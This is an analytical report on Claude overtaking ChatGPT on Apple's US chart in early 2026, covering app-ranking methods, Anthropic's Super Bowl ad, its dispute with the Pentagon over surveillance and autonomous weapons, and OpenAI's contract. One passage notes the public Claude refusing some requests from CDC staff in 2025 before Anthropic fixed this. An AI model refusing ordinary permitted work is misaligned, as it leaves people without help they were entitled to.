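# How Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

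## App rankings, and Claude's climb before the dispute (January to late February 2026)

Claude, made by Anthropic, and ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, are AI chatbots that answer questions, draft text and write computer code. On 28 February 2026 Claude passed ChatGPT for the first time on Apple's US chart of free iPhone apps. A day earlier the US government had cut ties with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. By then Claude had been climbing the chart for about a month, and its most visible boost in that time came from a television advertisement unrelated to the military.

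OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and its unexpected success brought chatbots to the general public. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Writing for CNN in *Anthropic's Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*, Gold describes Claude as a favourite of software engineers that had struggled to find a mainstream audience. In the week of the Super Bowl, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at roughly $500 billion and its users at more than 800 million. Anthropic was then raising money at a reported $350 billion, with a much smaller audience and its strength among business customers. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market and OpenAI 25%. An iPhone chart is therefore a poor measure of Anthropic's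 success, because companies that build Claude into their own software do so through a programming interface, and app data doesn't include that use.

### What Apple's chart ranks

Apple runs 175 regional storefronts and ranks apps separately in each country. This report concerns the top free chart in the United States. According to Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment that EU law requires the company to publish, Apple selects apps for its charts by the number of downloads over roughly the past 24 hours. The charts don't take into account how many people already have an app, how often they open it or whether they keep it.

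Apple ranks search results separately from its app charts, using more factors. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists ratings and reviews, downloads, launch date and how well an app's title and keywords match the query.

In *App store rank explained*, Apptopia, which sells estimates of app use, lists the three things it thinks now matter most to an app's rank: the number of new users, the time people spend in the app, and how fast downloads and use are growing. It believes that Apple averages all of these over four to seven days, and that ratings, reviews, keywords and uninstalls count for a little as well. Downloads alone probably decided rank until 2014, Apptopia says, and it calls the belief that they still do the biggest misconception about rank. Under the old system, a publisher with enough money for advertising could buy its way to the top, and Apple and Google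 wanted to help people find better apps. MacRumors' *Apple Implementing Changes to App Store Rankings to Promote Better App Discovery* had already reported changes in 2013.

Apptopia's main example is Instagram, which ranked in the US top 20 on nearly every day of a two-year period even though most Americans who want Instagram already have it. Apptopia estimates that the US population would have had to double for Instagram to earn that rank through downloads alone.

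Apple's account deserves more weight. The company knows its own rule and described it in a regulatory document in 2025, whereas Apptopia inferred the rule from outside, using samples from 2021. The Instagram argument also depends on Apptopia's own estimate of how many downloads a top-20 place requires, and it counts every download as a new person, though people reinstall apps when they change phones. Still, Apple's description is a single line about how apps get onto the charts, and it does not rule out other factors in how Apple orders them.

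The disagreement matters less for Claude than one might expect, because under both accounts a burst of new installs raises an app's ranking, and a small app can outrank an enormous one. Suppose a drawing app called Kite comes out on a Monday, a celebrity mentions it, and 90,000 Americans install it by Tuesday evening. On the same day, 40,000 people install a messaging app that 30 million Americans already open daily. By Apple's rule, Kite ranks above the messaging app even though it has at most 90,000 users. If half of them delete it on Wednesday, Kite can keep its place as long as enough new users arrive. On Apptopia's account, the messaging app would get some credit for its heavy use, so the two would rank closer together. But Apptopia also observes that fast downloads can take an app to the top more readily in Apple's store than in Google's.

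### Downloads, users and uninstalls

News reports about Claude and ChatGPT tend to mix several different measures. Downloads, such as Kite's 90,000 on Tuesday, count newcomers over a period. Daily active users (DAU) are the people who open an app on a given day, and are the closest of these measures to the size of its audience. An app's DAU share is its portion of the combined daily users of a fixed set of chatbot apps. Someone who opens two chatbots on the same day counts twice in that total, and Apptopia estimates that one in five AI users now uses more than one app. Uninstalls count deletions from phones, but deleting an app doesn't close the account or cancel a subscription, and the person may keep using the chatbot in a web browser.

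Reports often give these measures as a day-over-day change, the percentage difference from the day before. That percentage means little without the starting number. An app that goes from 1,000 daily downloads to 3,000 has grown by 200%, while one that goes from 100,000 to 110,000 has grown by only 10% but added five times as many downloads.

Apple can count downloads exactly, and Anthropic and OpenAI can count their own users, but all three publish such numbers rarely and in round figures. Most of the numbers in this episode come from the app-analytics firms Sensor Tower, Appfigures, Apptopia and Similarweb. Apptopia, which is fairly open about its method, takes the public chart positions and uses its own reconstruction of the ranking formula to estimate how many downloads would produce each rank. It says firms in its industry use four to seven days of history to estimate a single day's downloads.

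If a firm infers downloads from rank, a rise in its estimated downloads does not independently confirm a rise in rank. And if Apple uses a window of about 24 hours, a model that assumes a week-long window will tend to spread a sudden spike over the neighbouring days.

Chart positions don't measure daily use or deletions. Firms estimate these by scaling up data from panels, which are samples of phones whose activity they can observe. A panel will contain many ChatGPT users and relatively few Claude users, so the daily percentages for Claude are less reliable.

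### Where the two apps stood in January

ChatGPT usually ranked highest among chatbots on the chart. When Smith (2025, *Apple has a new AI problem*) checked the US ranking in August 2025, ChatGPT was first, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok was sixth and Google's Gemini was 57th. Musk was then threatening to sue Apple, which had a partnership with OpenAI, claiming that Apple made it impossible for any other AI company to reach first place. But the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had reached first place in the same store in January 2025, months after Apple and OpenAI announced their partnership. Claude's overtaking of ChatGPT in February 2026 was therefore a first for Claude, but not for a rival chatbot. Meta's agent app Muse also passed ChatGPT in September 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*).

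OpenAI announced in late February that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal* (2026) reports those figures alongside Apptopia data showing that ChatGPT's share of daily US users of chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. Nolan gives Apptopia's figures for ChatGPT's main rivals over the same year: Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%.

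ChatGPT's audience kept growing even as its market share fell. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's monthly users rose 5% between August and November 2025, while Gemini's rose 30%. In Apptopia's data, ChatGPT lost 23.8 percentage points of share over the year, and Gemini and Grok together gained 24.1. The combined share of all the other apps barely changed, going from about 14.6% to 14.3%, so if Claude was winning users from ChatGPT in 2025, it wasn't winning enough to move these numbers. ChatGPT's hold on the market had already weakened considerably before the Pentagon dispute.

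Claude ranked 124th on the US chart on 28 January, according to Sensor Tower data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Appfigures estimated in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) that Claude drew about 1.2 million downloads a month through most of 2025 and about 63,000 a day in mid-January 2026, a pace of just under 2 million a month. The firm put ChatGPT's January downloads at 56 million.

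Estimates of the gap between Claude's and ChatGPT's audiences vary by firm. Similarweb, whose numbers Gold cites, estimated that ChatGPT usually had more than 20 million daily app users and Claude fewer than 2 million, a gap of at least ten to one. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. Both comparisons date from early March, after Claude's best month to that point, so the gap in January was, if anything, wider.

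Claude's app had a small but committed user base. Apptopia found that its daily users spent 34.7 minutes a day in the app in January, the most of any chatbot it tracked. Appfigures estimated that Anthropic's monthly revenue from the app, after store fees, rose from $2.1 million in March 2025 to $6.2 million in December, while monthly downloads barely changed. In January Claude earned about $4.21 per download, close to what ChatGPT earned. But heavy use and spending by existing users do little to raise an app's position on a chart of new installs.

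### The Super Bowl advertisement

In January OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions, according to the law firm Cravath's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026). Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude and bought its first Super Bowl commercial. About 125 million people in the US watched the game on 8 February.

The commercial plays on people's habit of confiding in chatbots as they would in a therapist. A tactless product pitch interrupts an intimate conversation, followed by the slogan "Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude." *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collected delighted reactions from marketing people. Galloway, a marketing professor, argued that the joke worked because many people do use chatbots for therapy, and because OpenAI had already committed to advertising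 and could not easily promise to do without it. The marketing journalist Mark Ritson called the campaign the first effective piece of brand strategy by any AI company.

Anthropic released the campaign online before the Super Bowl, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 4 February, four days before the game. He admitted that the ads were funny and had made him laugh, but called them "deceptive" and "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's own principles ruled out advertisements of the kind they depicted. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* quotes the post at more length. Altman argued that advertising pays for access for people who can't afford a subscription, whereas Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". He wrote that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than people in the US used Claude. He also complained that Anthropic wanted to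 write the rules for what people could and couldn't do with AI, and by the end of February the Pentagon was making much the same complaint about Claude.

Galloway thought Altman's reply was a blunder, citing the old rule that a market leader never mentions the competition. He may be right, but nobody measured how the post affected Claude.

Several parties measured what happened around the Super Bowl, though their numbers need careful reading. In data that CNBC reported and Slashdot summarised, the French bank BNP Paribas found that visits to Anthropic's site rose 6.5% after the broadcast. Claude's daily active users rose 11%, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini. Claude had the largest gain of the three even though OpenAI, Google and Meta also advertised during the game, as EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* points out.

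Although Claude's percentage gain was larger, ChatGPT probably added more daily users after the Super Bowl. A Slashdot reader raised this possibility, asking whether ChatGPT's 2.7% was the larger gain given its size. By Similarweb's rough audience figures, Claude's 11% gain on fewer than 2 million people is at most 220,000, while ChatGPT's 2.7% gain on more than 20 million is at least 540,000.

Claude's downloads rose far more than its use. Appfigures estimates that daily downloads grew from about 63,000 in mid-January to 116,000 in early February, when Anthropic began teasing its Super Bowl commercial on social media. They passed 170,000 on the day of the game, 8 February, and peaked at 225,000 on 17 February. Daily revenue roughly doubled, from $270,000 to $545,000. In the week of 8 to 14 February, Claude's downloads were 211% above their mid-January level. Over the same period, downloads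 fell 2% for ChatGPT, 12% for Gemini, 15% for Grok and 18% for Perplexity, and were flat for DeepSeek.

Ariel concludes from this that the Super Bowl effect belonged entirely to Claude. The rivals' figures do rule out a general boom in chatbot apps, but they can't separate the commercial's effect from that of other Claude news between mid-January and mid-February. Anthropic reported, without publishing the data, that its programming tool Claude Code had record growth when it went viral in January. Updates to Claude in the weeks before the Pentagon dispute alarmed investors about the future of software companies, as Gold recounts, and put Anthropic in the financial news. The peak nine days after the commercial might be due to word of mouth, as Ariel supposes, but it might equally owe something to those updates.

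The advertisement more plausibly explains the early part of the climb. Downloads nearly doubled once the teasers appeared and jumped again on the night of the game, and it is hard to think of another reason for a jump that Sunday. Anthropic also reported a significant bump in sign-ups after the game, according to Fast Company's *This App Just Shot to #1*, but gave no number for it. Anthropic did report that free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, but it published that figure after the break with the government, so the figure covers both events.

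### Claude's rank from late January to 26 February

The campaign lifted Claude into the US top ten for the first time on 13 February, the Friday after the game. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it in 42nd place before Anthropic released the ads. If that figure is right, Claude had climbed some 80 places within days of its late-January low, before the campaign began. The January enthusiasm for Claude Code may have spilled over to the app. Or Claude may have been 42nd a few days into the teasers, since the reports date the ranking only to "early February" or "before the release".

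Claude's ranking after 13 February is harder to establish because the published accounts conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude stayed in the top ten from the Super Bowl campaign onwards. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store*, drawing on Sensor Tower, puts it in the top 20 for much of February. But Lee, who works at Sensor Tower, writes that Claude jumped more than 20 places from 22 February to reach first, which means it must have started at 22nd or lower. Dataconomy reports Sensor Tower's positions for the following Wednesday and Thursday.

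| Date (2026) | Claude on the US top free chart | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 124th | Lee |
| End of January | 131st | Mobile Marketing Reads |
| Early February | about 42nd | Gold |
| 13 February | in the top ten for the first time | 9to5Mac |
| 22 February | 22nd or lower (inferred) | Lee |
| 25 February | 6th | Dataconomy |
| 26 February | 4th | Dataconomy |

Lee's figure and the "much of February" version can both be true, since Claude could have spent a week or more in the top 20 and dropped out by Sunday 22 February. The claim of an unbroken run in the top ten contradicts Lee's figure. It is probably wrong, because Quiroz-Gutierrez names no source for it, while Lee had the daily ranks.

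Download figures give some reason to doubt that Claude fell out of the top 20. On 20 February, Ariel wrote that Claude's downloads had not yet fallen below 200,000 a day and wondered whether this was a new normal. A drop out of the top 20 within two days of that would be abrupt. But Appfigures' totals cover Google's store as well as Apple's, so Claude could have slipped among American iPhone owners while the total held up. An app's rank can also fall because other apps' downloads rise.

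Claude probably climbed the rankings twice in February. The first climb followed the advertisement, peaked around the middle of the month and had partly reversed by 22 February. The second took Claude from 22nd place or lower to sixth in three days, which fits Apple's 24-hour count better than Apptopia's weekly average. This climb began before the government cut ties with Anthropic on 27 February, but the company's argument with the Pentagon was already public, and Anthropic told CNN that sign-ups hit a record as the argument intensified that week. Claude ranked fourth on Thursday 26 February, the day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept its contract terms.

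## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (to 27 February 2026)

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024 under conditions that Anthropic set. Both sides seemed content with this arrangement for more than a year, but in the autumn of 2025 they began to argue over the conditions. The dispute became public in January 2026 and came to a head within a few hours on Friday 27 February, the deadline for Anthropic to accept replacement terms.

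### Claude's place in the military

Anthropic reached the government's classified networks through two larger companies. In 2013 Amazon formed a partnership with the intelligence agencies that led to its cloud handling secret material. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) credits that partnership with part of Anthropic's head start. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform approved for material up to "secret" and run by Palantir, a data-analysis company that does a lot of defence work. Scientific American writes that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) to operate inside classified systems.

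In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers. The models could analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Users had to accept a usage policy that restricted what they could do with Claude. The military's policy was looser than the public one, according to the uncontested facts in the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two restrictions that became known as Anthropic's red lines.

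The Pentagon raised no security concerns about the policy at the time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025, its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That is at most about $8.3 million a month, about a third more than the $6.2 million Appfigures estimates Claude's app earned in December.

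OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also took part in a Pentagon pilot programme that year. But only Anthropic's technology ran on classified systems, according to *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, for which Frenkel, Metz and Barnes interviewed a dozen people who knew about the negotiations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, later described a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how much they depended on one company, Ma reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026).

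Anthropic had little power to enforce its red lines. Once a model was on a military system, the company couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Fortune (2026) reported during the dispute that Anthropic had also built the two restrictions into Claude. Training does affect what a model will agree to do, but the court's account, based on sworn evidence that the government did not rebut, describes the military policy as purely contractual. The Pentagon could probably have crossed either line without Anthropic finding out.

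### From "woke AI" to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", which officials and reporters also phrased as "all lawful purposes" or "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

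Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, negotiated mainly with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In early December he asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration told Semafor that Amodei told him to check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael (*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). Sources close to Anthropic said the company had offered to cover missile defence.

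These accounts may describe the same conversation. Michael later testified that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its red lines, but that the military would have to call and ask for them in real time. Anthropic may have seen this as flexibility, while Michael thought the company was asking for a say in the middle of a war.

In a memo on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in every AI services contract. One section of the memo was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, he announced that the military would use xAI's chatbot Grok and criticized "woke AI". Semafor reported that this remark was aimed at Anthropic. He also said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

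The Trump administration and Anthropic were already at odds before the contract gave them a specific issue to dispute. In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of scaring people to get regulation that suited it, and Trump officials had complained about the company's hiring of people from the Biden administration. WBUR (2026) therefore probably oversimplifies when it attributes the "woke" label only to Anthropic's limits on military use.

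Emails disclosed in court in June show that the two negotiators barely changed their positions. In January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed limits, saying the limits reflected how the models behaved, not doubts about the military's expertise. Michael replied that they were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Meanwhile, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times.

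On 13 February Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, in a comment to one of the military's software suppliers. The court record doesn't name the operation, though the timing fits Venezuela. It's also unclear from the record whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about whether Claude could do the job. Before the break, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

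Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon for less than an hour on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until Friday evening to accept "all lawful uses". The court puts the deadline at 5:00 p.m., while the Pentagon's spokesman and most news reports say 5:01.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other treated it as essential. The Pentagon could answer that it had presented them as alternatives, but it is hard to believe that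 officials who considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude also thought the company might sabotage it.

The Pentagon sent what it called its final offer on Wednesday night. Anthropic responded that the new wording came with "legalese" that would let the military ignore the safeguards whenever it liked, as Axios' *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable* (2026) reports. By then the Pentagon had asked contractors including Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Anthropic. On Thursday Amodei publicly refused the demand, and Michael called him a liar with a "God complex". That day, more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on military use of Gemini.

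### The arguments

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might prove critical to national defence. He did not oppose them on principle, but said that today's AI was too unreliable for them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also said they needed oversight and guardrails that "don't exist today". According to Amodei, Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

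Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. With some patience, an analyst who had a month of phone locations for a city could work out where one resident sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and whether that person attended a protest. AI could do this for every resident at once. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI's capabilities, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

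The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and that within those limits the government decides. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a post quoted by Fortune that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Michael told Pirate Wires that he could not foresee every exception the military might need, and he dismissed surveillance and autonomous weapons as "red herrings".

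This argument has merit whatever one thinks of Hegseth. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic, and a company with different values could use the same contractual power to block things that most people want the military to do. Vague limits are also a practical problem. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to work out what counts as illegal surveillance of Americans.

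The Pentagon was less persuasive when it described the limits as a veto over operations. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off during a mission or see what the mission was. A model might refuse a request, as the public version of Claude did for some staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But Anthropic worked with the agency to fix that, and military users had a separate version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon was also free to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was "to cancel the contract".

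### Where the two sides really differed

Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two exceptions should have restricted it very little. It could still have refused them on principle, since a concession to Anthropic would encourage other suppliers to write their own rules. But the final negotiations suggest that the two sides disagreed about which uses to allow, at least for surveillance.

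On the last afternoon, according to Frenkel and colleagues, Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But it wanted a binding promise that the military would not use Claude on the unclassified commercial data. Amodei had described that practice a day earlier as legal and dangerous.

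The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes a podcast in which Michael later complained that Anthropic didn't want the Pentagon to "bulk collect public information on people" with its AI. The magazine is strongly partisan, but the quotation agrees with the account in the Times. The Pentagon could sincerely deny wanting mass surveillance if it used the term only for illegal surveillance, while Anthropic also used it for some legal practices.

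The gap is harder to measure for weapons. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that senior officials must approve certain systems before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for "urgent military need". An "all lawful purposes" contract would therefore let the Pentagon put Claude in such a weapon once officials had given any required approval or waived the review. No published account shows that it planned to do so.

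The wording of the drafts mattered for the same reason. The Pentagon had repeatedly qualified its commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reporting by The Atlantic. Amodei wrote to Michael on 26 February that the latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Such a qualifier leaves the decision to whoever judges what is appropriate, and Anthropic could not have seen how that judgment was made.

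### 27 February, hour by hour

Anthropic learned on Friday morning that Hegseth's team was ready to make an important concession on those qualifying phrases. That morning, Trump told Hegseth that he had already written a post attacking the company. All times are Eastern.

Trump published the post at 3:47 p.m., over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

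The talks continued anyway. Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives when the post appeared, and people on both sides thought they disagreed over only a few words, all about surveillance. Minutes before the deadline, he demanded to speak to Amodei. The executives told him Amodei was in a meeting with his leadership team and needed more time. The Pentagon did not extend the deadline.

At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He wrote that, effective immediately, no company that did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

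The designation comes from a law Congress passed because it feared that the global market in information technology left military systems open to attack. The law covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. The defence secretary can exclude a risky supplier from certain sensitive systems, but must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify Congress. The Pentagon had never publicly applied the label to an American company.

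Hegseth's post went well beyond that law. Under the statute, a company that makes boots for the Army could still use Claude to answer customers' emails, because those emails have nothing to do with a sensitive military system, but the post would make the company choose between Claude and the Army. The post also preceded Michael's four-page justification, dated 2 March, and the formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March. Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a fear that the company might disable or alter its models during operations. Anthropic sued, and a judge later ruled the measures illegal.

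Some agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude.

Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. The company said it had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the negotiations. It repeated its reasons for the two exceptions, said that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and promised to challenge any designation in court. It also told individual customers that their access to Claude was "completely unaffected", and the government's order did not stop ordinary Americans from installing the app.

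At about 10 p.m., OpenAI's Sam Altman was on the phone with Michael, finishing a deal to supply AI for classified systems. He announced it on X later that night. The two men had started discussing it on Wednesday, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, and had a rough framework within a day. So Michael already had an alternative when he refused Anthropic more time. Sources told Frenkel and colleagues that Michael preferred Altman, who had courted the administration, to Amodei. According to The Next Web, Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, which had recently accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. That is a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that it decided the outcome.

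### OpenAI's contract and Anthropic's red lines

Altman presented the deal as preserving the limits Anthropic had wanted. In a post that techyes reproduces, he wrote that two of OpenAI's most important principles were a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He said that the Pentagon agreed with both, that law and policy already reflected them, and that the contract included them.

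The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published part of the contract. OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement on classified uses of AI, including Anthropic's. But the contract language it published allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

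| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's original contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's AI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
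| High-stakes automated decisions | Not one of the two red lines | Prohibited where law or policy requires a human to approve them |
| Means of checking | Contract only, with no view of military prompts | Contract, OpenAI's own safety filters, cloud-only access and cleared OpenAI staff |

OpenAI's weapons clause applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It prohibits nothing in cases where none of these requires human control. The surveillance clause has a similar gap. An agency could argue that location records for sale on the open market aren't "private information", or that a search within legal limits isn't "unconstrained". Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, concluded that the published language did not give OpenAI a right like Anthropic's to forbid otherwise lawful uses.

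OpenAI replied that its protections didn't depend on the contract's wording alone. It said it would run the models in its own cloud setup, with programs to detect forbidden uses, and would not install them on "edge devices" such as drones. It could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. These protections gave OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic, which couldn't see how the military used Claude. But the detection programs can enforce only the contract's rules, unless OpenAI is prepared to block uses that the contract allows.

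Cloud hosting is a weaker safeguard against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggested. It keeps the model from running on a drone, but a model in a data centre could still select a target and send the coordinates over a network. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had turned down a cloud-only compromise during the negotiations.

OpenAI also wrote that its contract fixed the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so that later changes could not loosen them. The published text supports this claim best for weapons, where it cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. For surveillance, it cites several laws and an executive order but does not explicitly exclude later amendments. Parts of the contract that OpenAI did not publish may settle the question.

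OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company, including Anthropic. Those terms would not have resolved the disagreement that ended Anthropic's talks, because OpenAI's original contract did not mention commercially purchased data on Americans. OpenAI added a clause about such data on 2 March.

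## The boycott and Claude's ten days at the top (28 February to 9 March 2026)

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal late on Friday 27 February. By Saturday evening Claude was first on Apple's US chart of free apps and ChatGPT was second, as Mobile Marketing Reads reported. Claude stayed first into the second week of March. During that time a boycott of ChatGPT spread, Anthropic struggled to keep its service running, and OpenAI went back to the Pentagon to change its contract.

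### First place on Apple's charts and on Google's

Claude reached first place in the App Store on Saturday 28 February, though some reports say Sunday 1 March. Lee, using Sensor Tower's data, and Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) both give Saturday, and the two firms track the charts separately. The later date seems to come from when 9to5Mac published its story. *Claude hits #1 on the App Store* came out on Sunday and described Claude as first "right now", and the site later gave that Sunday as the day Claude reached first place.

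Chatbots held the top three places that weekend, with Google's Gemini third, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude grabs top spot in App Store after Trump's ban*. By Monday Gemini had slipped to fourth.

Claude also reached first place on Apple's charts in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Switzerland, according to Appfigures data cited in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Milan (2026) noted at the time, in *Anthropic*, that Claude was second in Germany on Sunday. It was first there from Monday 2 March, about two days later than in the United States.

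Anthropic's own claims covered more countries but used narrower rankings. Later that week the company said Claude was the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries, though not necessarily first overall, since games or shopping apps could have ranked higher. A spokesperson also told EMARKETER (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*) that Claude was among the top ten productivity apps in 80 countries, up from one country at the start of 2025. The productivity chart covers a single category, so ranking highly there is easier than in the overall chart.

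The same spokesperson said Claude ranked 42nd on 8 February, the day of the Super Bowl. Press reports had dated that rank only to early February. Claude had been in the top ten "nearly every single day" since then, the spokesperson said, which is consistent with the lower rank on 22 February that Sensor Tower's data implies. Anthropic had released its advertisements online several days before the game, so they may explain some of the climb to 42nd as well as the climb after it.

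Claude took longer to pass ChatGPT on Google Play, the store for Android phones. On Monday 2 March, Quiroz-Gutierrez found Claude fifth there in the United States and ChatGPT second. EMARKETER, checking at about the same time, found Claude fourth in the United States and second in Canada, with ChatGPT first in both countries. Small differences like these are normal because the rankings change during the day. Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* reported that Claude had passed ChatGPT on the US Google Play chart by Wednesday 4 March, though ChatGPT still led in Germany. Soon afterwards, 9to5Google's *Claude hits one million daily signups, passing ChatGPT in Google Play Store* reported that Claude was first in the United States on both Google Play and the App Store.

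### QuitGPT and "Cancel ChatGPT"

Users shared the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" on Reddit and X, and some posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that one Reddit post headed "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" drew 30,000 upvotes.

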